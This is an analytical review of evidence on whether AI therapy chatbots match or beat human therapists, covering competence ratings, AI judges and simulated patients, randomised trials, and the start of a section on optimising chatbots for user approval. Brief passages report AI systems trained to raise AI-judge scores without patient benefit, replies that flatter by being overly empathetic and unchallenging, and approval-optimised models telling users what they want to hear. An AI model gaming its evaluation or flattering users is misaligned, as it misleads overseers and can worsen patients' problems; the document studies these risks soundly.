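According to Huang and colleagues, a 1986 study of human therapists put the scale's reliability between raters at 0.59, so about 41% of the variation in scores was error. If scores have a standard deviation of 6.5, the typical error in one rating is 6.5 × √0.41, or 4.2 points. A session rated 40 could then plausibly have a true score anywhere from 32 to 48. Averaging two independent raters would raise the reliability to 0.74.

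Better training also helps. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, sent their raters to a two-day workshop and kept checking their ratings against each other. Agreement reached 0.85 to 0.95, though on only three practice sessions. The raters used a revised version of the scale, with 12 items, a maximum score of 72 and a passing threshold of 36. A score of 38 passes on the revised scale but fails on the original, so anyone comparing an AI's score with a therapist's has to check which version each came from.

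### How patients rate the alliance

Observers can't feel what the patient feels, so researchers also ask patients about the therapeutic alliance. A common questionnaire, the short Working Alliance Inventory, has 12 statements about the patient's bond with the therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. One is that the patient believes the therapist likes them.

Scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In Bergvall and colleagues' study, patients filled in the questionnaire at their fifth session and averaged 75.2 on a scale from 12 to 84 (SD 9.45). Even if every user gave an AI full marks, it could beat these therapists by only (84 − 75.2) / 9.45, or 0.93 SD.

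The crowding probably has several causes. Patients who dislike their therapist may have left before the fifth session. Those who stay may not want to criticise someone who is trying to help them, and most have no second therapist to compare with. The scale leaves an excellent therapist little room to score above a good one, just as the PHQ-9 leaves mildly ill patients little room to improve, so a tie on alliance is little help in judging which of two therapists is better.

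### Limbic's 227 sessions

Limbic's 2026 study is the strongest evidence of superhuman performance so far, and its design is better than that of most rating studies. Rollwage and colleagues randomised 227 people to a live, unscripted text session with a general-purpose language model, the same model with Limbic's software added, or a licensed CBT therapist. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. A panel of 22 clinicians then scored the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

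According to Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, the added software checks each message for emotional states and safety risks, and revises the model's draft reply before the user sees it. It also takes the session through fixed stages, from setting an agenda to closing. Several of these stages correspond to items on the CTRS, so the system is well suited to the scale the clinicians used.

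Limbic reports that models with the software scored higher than the human therapists on every aspect of competence, including empathy. They also scored 43% higher than the same models without it. That percentage doesn't show whether either version was competent. If the models without the software averaged 28 points, a 43% improvement would bring them to 40, just enough to pass.

The most direct support for a claim of superhuman performance is that 74.3% of AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. In its summary, Limbic attributes this figure to "clinician wellbeing ratings" but doesn't define the term, so the figure may not refer to the CTRS. Limbic's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, gives the figure without naming any measure.

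If human and AI scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average AI session would score about 1.9 SDs above the average human session. The top tenth of human scores begins 1.28 SDs above the human average, and for 74.3% of AI scores to lie above that point, the AI average must be another 0.65 SD higher. When researchers measure symptoms, differences between psychotherapies are rarely a quarter as large.

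But the comparison includes only 26 human sessions, which Emora Health reports were conducted by six therapists. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) also gives six therapists. The top tenth of 26 sessions is just two or three, so the point where it begins is uncertain by about 0.66 SD in either direction, even if we treat the sessions as independent. Another 26 sessions from equally good therapists could have changed the 74.3% to anything from about 50% to 90%. Even 50% is far above the 10% we would expect if the AI were no better than the humans, so luck with the sessions is a poor explanation for the AI's lead, though it does make the size of that lead uncertain.

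The larger problem is that the six therapists may not have included one of the best. If Limbic had picked them at random from the profession, the chance that at least one was in the top tenth would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, so more likely than not, the AI was never compared with a therapist of that rank. If a study had sampled hundreds of therapists, beating the top tenth of sessions would be impressive. It would usually be harder than beating the average session of a top-tenth therapist, because the best sessions combine skill with luck. But with only six therapists, the best sessions show only how well those six could do at their best.

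The therapists also had to type, whereas they usually talk with patients and use tone of voice, facial expressions and silence. Someone who types 40 words a minute can write at most 1,200 words in half an hour, and has to read and think in that time as well. An AI produces a reply of any normal length within seconds. A human therapist may therefore run out of time before reaching the homework, and lose points for it. The result is good evidence about who conducts better typed sessions, but much weaker evidence about whether AI is better than therapists who work as they normally do.

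Users' own ratings don't show whether the AI outperformed the therapists either. Limbic reports that the ratings for AI and humans were statistically indistinguishable. But if about 100 people used the enhanced AI and 26 saw a therapist, the 95% confidence interval around a difference of zero would run from about −0.43 to 0.43 SD. The AI could have formed a noticeably better or worse alliance without the study detecting it.

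Limbic sells the software, its own researchers led the study, and in the press release a former health-insurance executive calls the research "a revolution for health plans". These ties are a good reason for an independent team to repeat the study with more therapists, though they don't make the ratings wrong. Therapist Brief, a newsletter for clinicians, makes the same point and lists what the paper does not establish, including dropout rates, adverse events and how patients fare compared with standard therapy. Limbic does report that app users with the most exposure to its software recovered more often than others, but it didn't assign exposure at random.

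### An independent chatbot scores about the same as therapists

A team at Aarhus University in Denmark used a version of the same scale and got a much less dramatic result. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that Arthur Herbener and colleagues gave 65 university students a single 30-minute session with a chatbot. The students had everyday problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. A second AI model tracked the time and signaled when the chatbot should move to the next phase, so this system had some supervision too.

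Trained graduate students rated the transcripts. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1 out of 66, and it reached the threshold of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Herbener's team also pooled 18 earlier studies of human therapists, who averaged 40.3. When the team included only the six best-conducted studies, the difference between the chatbot and the therapists was no longer statistically significant.

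The chatbot scored higher than the humans on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, and lower on skills specific to CBT, including guided discovery and adapting its strategy to the individual. Its scores varied a lot between sessions, which surprised Herbener. A patient could therefore get a bad session even though the chatbot's average was close to the human one.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. They used different AI systems and different human benchmarks. Limbic's therapists had to type, while those in the 18 earlier studies presumably worked mostly in speech, since the scale's developers meant it for audio or video recordings. This difference probably matters, because typing may have made the human therapists in Limbic's study look worse.

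In Herbener's comparison, the raters knew they were scoring an AI, and the human scores came from different patients and raters. A gap of 2.2 points between separate studies means very little when reliability is 0.59 and each research group can develop its own idea of what deserves a 4. Neither study shows that AI scores higher than the best therapists in their usual setting.

### Ratings of single replies

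Many comparisons use a single patient message instead of a session. Researchers show people the message with two possible replies and ask which reply is better. These studies are cheap and easy to blind, and people often prefer the AI's reply.

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared licensed therapists' answers to 90 questions from strangers on a public website with answers to the same questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The study's 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists rated the AI answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful, and liked them better overall. The therapists also found the AI answers more professionally acceptable. Yet about three quarters of the users would rather go to a human for help, and 70% of the therapists were "extremely unlikely" to recommend AI for the kind of advice a therapy session provides.

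Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, instead used replies from real sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a relative of CBT that teaches people to make room for painful thoughts and still act on their values. GPT-5.2 wrote replies to the patient at emotional moments in the transcripts. Eleven raters, nearly all licensed therapists or psychiatrists, compared ten pairs of replies without knowing who or what had written each one. On a seven-point scale, they gave the AI 5.30 and the human therapists 3.52.

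The therapists did far worse than the AI in these ratings, but their sessions came from a research project that had found the therapy highly effective. The raters judged only 38% of the therapists' replies to be consistent with ACT, the therapy they were delivering. It seems more likely that isolated replies are a bad guide to therapy than that effective therapists were mostly doing it wrong. Across the larger set of transcripts, the therapists' replies averaged 30 words and GPT-5.2's averaged 84. Much of a good session consists of short remarks, or pauses that let the patient go on, and these look poor in a transcript. The AI also benefited from the conversation a human therapist had already built.

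The AI's advantage nearly disappears when therapists write at similar length and have time to think. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, studied online CBT, in which therapists routinely answer patients in writing. Four psychologists had up to 30 minutes for each reply and typically took 18. The AI's replies were only about 5% longer than theirs. The 54 clinicians who rated the replies blind saw little difference, on a scale from 1 to 5:

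| Quality | AI | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Following the treatment plan | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant. The AI was Llama 3.1, which is older than GPT-5.2, so a newer model might have done better. The study used only five invented patient messages, all about persistent physical symptoms, so the result may not hold for other kinds of problem.

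The clinicians were more critical of the AI in their written comments than in their scores. They described its replies as polished but generic, sometimes excessively empathetic, and at times so unchallenging that they might encourage patients to keep avoiding things. They often praised the human replies for balancing empathy with concrete suggestions for change. Only 30 of the 54 clinicians commented, and people with complaints may be more likely to write. Still, the comments point to a weakness of empathy ratings, because a warm reply that agrees with a frightened patient's reasons for staying at home may score well and still make the problem worse.

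Blinding was also imperfect. The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI's, where guessing would give 50%. They often recognised the human replies by their uneven style. If clinicians can also distinguish human from AI replies in Limbic's transcripts, their opinions of AI may influence their scores, though we can't tell in which direction.

### AI patients and AI judges

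Testing with real patients and expert raters is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly replace both with AI. A simulated patient is a language model told to play someone with a particular history. Huang and colleagues gave their simulated patients profiles containing core beliefs, automatic thoughts and typical behaviour. A developer can run thousands of conversations with simulated patients overnight, including ones that would be unethical to try on a suicidal person.

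Simulated patients are useful for finding mistakes, but they can't show that a treatment works, because there is no real patient whose sleep or mood could improve. A simulation can report feeling less hopeless without anyone's hopelessness easing. Even human actors may be poor substitutes for patients. Bergvall and colleagues cite two studies that found only a weak association between therapists' competence with actors and their competence with real patients.

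AI judges, which are language models that score transcripts, have done better. Huang and colleagues gave one the CTRS items and some examples, and its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.56 on average, compared with about 0.58 between the two experts. By this test, the judge was nearly as good as a second expert, but that is a low standard. Huang and colleagues trained their AI therapist on only nine of the 11 items because the experts agreed too little on the other two, guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques.

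AI judges also tend to give higher scores than human raters. In *Mind Companion*, human raters gave the AI 5.30 and the therapists 3.52, while an AI judge gave them 6.65 and 4.47. Both put the AI ahead, but the AI judge widened the gap from 1.78 to 2.18 points. Kamber and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable for ranking systems but not for absolute scores.

AI judges are more reliable on some qualities of a reply than on others. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four AI judges with three human experts on replies to 1,000 patients. On guidance, the judges ranked the competing models much as the experts did, with consistency between 0.85 and 0.95. On safety, where a wrong score could do the most harm, consistency was only 0.26 to 0.69. The judges also rated empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points too high on a five-point scale. These judges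 were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better.

Evaluation can become circular when AI takes every role. Witte (2025) had a language model play the client in real therapy transcripts and rate its satisfaction with different replies. The model often rated AI replies higher than the real therapist's. The AI replies may have been better, or the model may give higher ratings to text that resembles its own.

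Developers can also train an AI directly on the scores. Huang and colleagues let a small model practise on simulated patients and rewarded it when the AI judge gave it higher CTRS scores. Its average rating from human experts also rose, from 15% to 57% of the maximum. On the full scale, that would be a rise from about 10 points to 38, nearly the human average in Herbener's comparison. But no real patients took part, so the improvement isn't evidence that anyone would recover faster. Once developers train systems to score well on the CTRS, we may learn less from an AI's high score than from a therapist's, because the therapist learned the same skills by treating people.

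### Do higher ratings mean better outcomes?

All of this matters more because patients of highly rated therapists don't reliably do better. Researchers have looked for this link for decades, and the results are surprisingly weak. A 2010 meta-analysis by Webb, DeRubeis and Barber found no significant correlation between therapists' competence and patients' outcomes. Bergvall and colleagues summarise that meta-analysis and another from 2022, reporting non-significant correlations of 0.03 to 0.07 and one small but significant correlation of 0.17. A 2014 meta-analysis of CBT alone found a stronger link, 0.24 across mixed disorders and 0.38 for depression.

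Bergvall and colleagues also tested the link at two psychiatric clinics in Stockholm. Before treating patients, each therapist conducted a 45-minute session with an actor playing a patient with panic attacks and depression, and trained raters scored the session. About three quarters of the therapists passed the competence threshold, and their patients improved substantially. But patients of therapists who scored higher did no better than the other patients.

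This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The study had 85 patients and 23 therapists, and some patients lacked the scores needed for the analysis. With 75 independent patients, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.17 only about 30% of the time. This study's chance was lower because all of a therapist's patients shared one competence score. A session with an actor also may not reflect how therapists treat real patients.

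The choice of correlation matters enormously for AI. Suppose AI sessions really are 1.9 SDs better than human ones, as the Limbic figure suggests, and suppose that each step up in competence causes a proportional improvement in patients. The expected benefit is then 1.9 times the correlation:

| Correlation between competence and outcome | Expected benefit over average therapists (SD) | In PHQ-9 points, if the SD is 5 |
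| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 0.38 | 0.72 | 3.6 |

If the therapist effect is 5%, the true top tenth of therapists are ahead of average ones by about 0.39 SD. So the same ratings would imply that the AI is superhuman only if the highest of the three correlations is right.

Defenders of competence ratings reply that the research underestimates the link. They have a point. Ratings contain a lot of error, and error weakens correlations:

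$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{competence}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}}$$

where each *R* is a reliability. With 0.59 for competence and 0.85 for the symptom questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.21. Studies often use one or two sessions to represent a whole treatment, which adds more error because therapists do better with some patients than others. Most studies also include only trained therapists. If they all score between 38 and 45, researchers can't see what happens to the patients of someone who scores 15.

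Error in the ratings makes each additional point look less helpful than it is, so correcting for it raises the expected benefit of AI. If the reliability was 0.59, we should divide the benefits in the table by 0.59, which raises the middle one from 0.32 to 0.55 SD, well above the top tenth of therapists. A narrow range of skill lowers the correlation but doesn't change how much each point helps, so correcting for it wouldn't raise the expected benefit.

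But the larger estimates reflect the effect of competence only if competence causes the improvement. Causation may partly run the other way, because a motivated patient who does the homework makes a therapist look skilled. The link between competence and outcome was also smaller in studies that accounted for the alliance between therapist and patient, so part of the link may come from that relationship.

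The alliance has a more consistent link with outcomes. A meta-analysis of 72 CBT studies, cited by Bergvall and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.20, which accounts for 4% of the variation in outcomes. Again, patients who are already recovering may feel warmer towards their therapist. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) pooled 152 studies and found that therapists also contribute to the link, which suggests that recovering patients' warmer feelings don't fully explain it. In Limbic's study, AI and humans tied on users' ratings, so the link doesn't favour AI. Herbener also says it is still unclear whether warmth from a chatbot has the same clinical effect as warmth from a person once users know it comes from a machine. If it doesn't, the same alliance score could predict less improvement with an AI.

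The proportional assumption is even more doubtful. Bergvall and colleagues describe research in which more patients improved with the most competent therapists and more got worse with the least competent. They suggest that competence may hardly matter within a wide "good enough" range. That would explain why studies of trained therapists find little link between competence and outcomes, and it would make very bad ratings a serious warning. But scoring above the best humans would barely help patients. Developers would help people more by fixing a chatbot's worst sessions, such as the 35 in which Herbener's chatbot fell below the threshold, than by raising the scores of its best ones.

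## What trials of AI therapy have shown about patients

Ratings of sessions don't show whether patients get better, but several research teams have tested this in randomised trials. Most of the trials compared the AI with a waiting list or another chatbot. The few that compared it with people are recent, and their results are harder to interpret than the headlines suggest.

### Better than waiting

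The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College has been developing since 2019. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe the trial in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 US adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

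Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points after eight weeks. The team reported effect sizes against the waiting list of about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms. The raw depression scores give a smaller effect, since the gap of 3.5 points at four weeks divided by a standard deviation of about 6 is 0.58. The published figures presumably come from a statistical model that removes some of the variation between people. By either calculation, among people who had answered an advertisement, those given Therabot improved much more than those on the waiting list.

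Michigan Public (2025) went further, telling its audience that AI can deliver therapy "with as much efficacy as — or more than — human clinicians". Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) kept to the comparison the team had made, with a waiting list. The stronger claim had some basis in comments by the senior author, Nicholas Jacobson. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, he calls the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers", but also says that nothing replaces in-person care.

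No human therapist treated anyone in the Therabot trial, so it can't show how well therapists would have done with these patients. Its most quoted result is that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, but by week eight people on the waiting list had improved by about half as much. Therabot's published effect size for depression is close to the average of 0.95 that Cuijpers and colleagues found when comparing therapy with waiting lists. But Therabot's participants had volunteered to try a chatbot, and those who had to wait for it may have been disappointed, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

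Therabot also had help from staff, who stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. At that rate, a service with a million users would need more than a quarter of a million interventions over the same period. Michael Heinz, the first author, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

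A trial in an ordinary health service had a less favourable result. Researchers in London offered Wysa, another mental health chatbot, to people waiting for NHS Talking Therapies. According to *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, they invited 625 patients, of whom 99 consented. They randomised 76 and lost contact with 30. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. With only 46 patients left, the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. About five in six invited patients didn't consent, a problem that researchers don't see when they recruit volunteers through advertisements.

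### One AI against another

Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, in which the therapist helps people find small steps towards what they want. For three weeks, 44 adults used ChatMind, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. None of them was receiving psychiatric treatment.

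People who used ChatMind did 0.47 standard deviations better on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, than people who got no treatment, and those who used ChatGPT did 0.44 better. Kuta had predicted that ChatMind would do better than ChatGPT, but the estimated difference between them was 0.03. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's, so the true difference could be zero or about as large as either chatbot's estimated benefit.

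Even the benefit over no treatment is doubtful. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression scale, which measures how much depression interferes with people's lives. The improvement of about 2.7 points on the PHQ-9 was below the 3.3 points that Kuta gives as the smallest clinically important difference. More than a third of participants didn't complete the final questionnaire.

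If the PHQ-9 result is right, ChatGPT may have produced most of the benefit without any special design. Putting worries into words three times a week might help, and so might expecting to feel better. The trial can't separate these explanations because the control group had neither the conversations nor a reason to expect improvement. A comparison group with an equally friendly chatbot that talked only about films would have been more informative.

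In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder, a disabling fear of how others will judge them, to AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy, AI-delivered CBT or a waiting list. Both therapies lasted four weeks and used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and participants didn't know which one they were receiving. The main measure was the Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN), a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68.

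The two AI therapies did not differ significantly. With only 34 people in each group, this adds only weak evidence for the "Dodo bird verdict", the claim that different therapies work about equally well. At the end of treatment, the 95% interval for the difference ran from about 0.8 standard deviations in favour of psychodynamic therapy to about 0.3 in favour of CBT.

Neither AI therapy significantly beat the waiting list at that point. People in the two treatment groups had improved by 0.79 and 0.72 standard deviations, but people on the waiting list had also improved, by 0.54. A month later, the psychodynamic version had a significant lead of 0.65 over the waiting list, while the CBT version's lead of 0.51 was still not significant. By then, 31 of the 34 people on the waiting list gave scores, compared with 20 in the psychodynamic group and 23 in the CBT group. If the people who left the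 treatment groups were the ones the AI hadn't helped, their absence could explain some or all of the later advantage.

Of the 45 users who answered a questionnaire about negative effects, 31 blamed the treatment for at least one, most often the return of unpleasant memories. Human therapy can also bring back such memories, so this isn't necessarily a sign of bad treatment.

### A chatbot against group therapy

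The largest comparison with human-led treatment involved 995 distressed university students in Israel. Researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks of group therapy, a waiting list or Kai, a chatbot used through WhatsApp or iMessage. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) summarises the results, published in *JAMA Network Open*. At the end of treatment, Kai users scored 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire than students in group therapy, and three months later they still scored 1.65 points lower.

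The first gap is about 0.45 standard deviations, which is larger than the estimated lead of the top tenth of therapists over average ones and, at face value, would be superhuman. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) report the averages behind this gap in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*. Their data appear to come from the same trial, though they count 977 students.

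| Average score | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety (GAD-7), before | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Anxiety, after 12 weeks | 6.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), before | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Depression, after 12 weeks | 6.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Students in group therapy became more anxious by the same amount as those on the waiting list, so Kai outperformed a human-led treatment that had no measurable effect on anxiety. The comparison on depression is fairer, because group therapy helped by 1.25 points compared with the waiting list. Kai's lead over group therapy on depression was only 0.65 points, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

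The format probably put group therapy at a disadvantage. One psychologist met about 20 students for 90 minutes a week, so equal speaking time would have given each person about four minutes. Kai users spent an average of 82 minutes a week on their own problems, whenever it suited them. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that access and personal tailoring may explain part of the difference. A university that can afford only large groups should take the result seriously, but it is weak evidence about how Kai compares with individual therapy.

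The trial began in April 2025, and the 12-day war between Israel and Iran that June may also have affected its results. The war could explain why untreated students became more anxious, and it could have made a chatbot that answers in the middle of the night unusually useful. Only 7% of the waiting-list students who started at 10 or above on the GAD-7 finished below 10. That is very low, since some high scores usually fall by chance alone, and it suggests that conditions were far from typical.

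Licensed clinicians also reviewed conversations with Kai that the software flagged as risky, and they could contact the student directly. According to EurekAlert!, a support team was available around the clock.

*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks with Woebot, an older chatbot, reduced depression about as much as a clinician-led CBT group did. The trial's report gave no effect size or significance test, so the result adds little evidence.

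### Homework comments from an AI or a therapist

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) comes closest to comparing AI with individual therapists. The Stockholm team recruited 263 adults for a nine-week online course based on a self-help book. The course taught people about social anxiety and set them exercises, such as entering situations they feared. About once a week, an AI wrote comments on participants' homework in two of the six groups, and 13 therapists did so in two others. A fifth group took the course without comments, and a sixth was put on a waiting list.

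The AI had a much smaller role than Therabot or Kai. Everyone taking the course had the same material, and the AI contributed about one message a week. A licensed psychologist read each message before it went out and never changed any of them. Ten of the 13 therapists were psychology students in their final semester of clinical training, and the other three were licensed psychologists.

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that SPIN scores fell from around 40 to about 28 with AI comments and 26 with therapists' comments. The raw averages are 28.2 and 24.2, but these cover only people who completed the last questionnaire, 48 of 88 for each source of comments. Hlynsson and colleagues also used the weekly scores of those who dropped out and estimated a difference of 1.15 points, or 0.10 standard deviations, in the therapists' favour, which was not statistically significant.

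A non-significant difference doesn't prove equivalence, so the team had planned a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that one treatment is not worse than another by more than a set margin, in this case 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points. To pass, the AI needed a 95% interval that ruled out any larger deficit. The interval ran from 3.62 points better than the therapists to 5.91 points worse, so the AI failed.

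Failing the test doesn't show that the AI comments were worse. In a second analysis, Hlynsson and colleagues estimated a 79% probability that the true difference was within the margin in either direction, a 17% probability that the AI comments were worse by more than the margin, and a 4% probability that they were better by more than the margin. The team had planned for 480 participants but stopped early with 263. With that many, they had only a 50–60% chance of passing the test even if the two kinds of comments were equally good.

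Passing the non-inferiority test would not have meant very much either. In the trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the team expected comments to add 0.46 standard deviations to the benefit of the course. An AI's comments could have added only about a third of that and still counted as non-inferior. The team registered the trial only in April 2026, the month recruitment ended, so the registration can't confirm that they chose the non-inferiority margin before any results came in.

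The comments may not have helped. People who received them finished 0.96 points worse than those who took the course without them, with an interval from 4.69 points better to 6.60 worse. Only 20 of the 44 people in the group without comments gave final scores, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. But as Hlynsson and colleagues point out, if weekly comments don't affect symptoms, patients will do equally well with the AI or the therapists, no matter how well either writes them.

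People who took the course, with or without comments, finished 1.23 standard deviations ahead of the waiting list. That is a larger effect than Therabot's, and some of these people had no therapist and no AI. A self-help book can also have a large effect compared with a waiting list, so such an effect doesn't show that a treatment works as well as a therapist.

The Stockholm trial also can't show whether the AI was superhuman. If therapists account for about 1.5% of the variation in outcomes in online CBT, as Feliciano and colleagues found, the top tenth are only about 0.2 standard deviations better than average. The trial's interval runs from 0.33 standard deviations better than its therapists to 0.53 worse, so the AI could have been as good as the best therapists or much worse than an average one.

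### Does support have to come from a person?

Some people object to comparing AI with therapists because they think support helps only if it comes from someone who cares. This objection is partly testable. If it is right, people should improve less when they believe a machine wrote the words, even if the words are just as good.

The Stockholm team also tested whether patients' beliefs about who was writing to them affected their results. The patients had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them. Half of those who received AI comments were told that a therapist was writing, and half of those who had a therapist were told that it was an AI. The therapists didn't know which patients had been told this. At the end, patients who had been told "AI" were 0.73 points better off than those who had been told "therapist", with an interval from 5.52 points better to 4.06 points worse.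 Both groups rated the therapeutic alliance about the same. According to Stockholm University, some patients who received AI comments wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well.

This is surprising, because before the trial 74% of people found the treatment more credible when they imagined a therapist writing the comments. Expectations can also have a large effect on social anxiety. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which some patients took a real drug but believed it was a placebo that merely caused side effects. Fewer than a third as many of these patients responded as patients who knew the drug was real.

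However, many people in the Stockholm trial doubted what they had heard. At the end, they guessed who had written their comments, on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| Who wrote the comments | Who participants heard had written them | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapist | Therapist | 58 |
| Therapist | AI | 30 |
| AI | Therapist | 35 |
| AI | AI | 22 |

Participants who received AI comments but were told that a therapist wrote them still leaned towards thinking the writer was AI. Even those who were correctly told that they had a therapist were unsure. The label shifted the average guess by only 20 points, so the trial was a weak test of how firm beliefs about the writer would affect patients. It does suggest that telling patients when comments come from AI would do little harm, at least to people who sign up for a study that mentions AI in its advertisements.

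Labels matter more when people judge a reply's empathy. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues had an AI respond to people's accounts of emotional experiences, then attributed the replies to a person or an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study that found a slightly different effect: revealing the source raised the ratings of human replies but barely changed those of AI replies.

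These findings are compatible with the Stockholm result, because a reply can seem less caring without being less useful. The label in Rubin and colleagues' experiments mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and concern, which are less important in comments on a homework exercise. A man practising small talk with his colleagues may not mind who points out that he avoided eye contact. I wouldn't extend the Stockholm result to a woman whose husband has just died, because she may mind very much who says they are sorry.

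In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 90 anxious young adults in China four weeks of CBT from a chatbot, four weeks of CBT from trained undergraduates, or no treatment. Neither treatment did significantly better than no treatment in the main analysis, but participants rated the undergraduates' help as more beneficial than the chatbot's, and their comments described it as more flexible and emotionally supportive. Everyone in both treatment groups believed they were talking to an AI, so the label can't explain the difference in ratings. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so its weaknesses may not apply to current systems.

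The Israeli trial offers some evidence that a chatbot can provide some of the support that lonely people lack. Compared with the waiting list, Kai reduced anxiety by 2.9 points among the loneliest students and 1.1 points among the least lonely. The loneliest also wrote about twice as much to it. If only people could provide that support, we might have expected the loneliest students to benefit less than the others. But the drop in anxiety doesn't show that students became less lonely, and Shoshani and colleagues warn that relying on a chatbot could discourage some people from seeking human contact.

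Part of the objection is that someone may want another person to care about them, and a machine that deceives them into feeling cared for doesn't give them that. SPIN scores can't refute this, because they measure symptoms. It is a good reason to keep human therapists available to people who want them, but it doesn't show that AI is worse at treating social anxiety. People also seem to differ in how much they mind. When the Stockholm researchers offered to reveal who had written the comments, only about one in five participants wanted to know.

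### Heavy users, and the therapists AI has faced

Companies also have results from people who use their products outside trials, such as the higher recovery rate among Limbic's heaviest users. Self-selection could explain this difference, since people who have the energy to keep using an app may be more likely to recover anyway, and those it isn't helping tend to stop.

The same problem can arise inside a randomised trial. Among the students who had Kai, those who sent more messages improved more, even after Shoshani and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers randomised only access to Kai. The students chose how much to write, and by the last week 39% of them were no longer active. So although the comparison with the waiting list is evidence that access to Kai helped, the link between messages and improvement doesn't show that writing more would have helped anyone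 further.

None of the research teams selected therapists for having unusually good patient outcomes, and no published trial seems to have compared AI with such therapists. These trials compared AI with psychologists leading groups of about 20, undergraduates pretending to be software, and a team of therapists who were mostly students. The Stockholm researchers now plan a larger study to test whether AI comments are fully equivalent to therapists' comments. They are also interested in whether a psychologist who reviews AI drafts could help more patients, which may matter more to people on a waiting list than whether AI can outperform the best therapists.

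## What happens when a system is optimised for user approval

Companies change their chatbots much faster than researchers can run trials that measure symptoms. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in the model's first year. To judge whether a new version is better, developers rely heavily on evidence they can collect in days, including whether users like it. If millions of people prefer an AI to a therapist, it may be because the AI helps them or because it tells them what they want to hear.

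### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sometimes they see two replies and choose the better one. The company also records who came back the next day and how long they stayed.

Developers can use ratings and comparisons directly in training. With comparisons, they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will choose. It gives each reply a score, *r*, and a common formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

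$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

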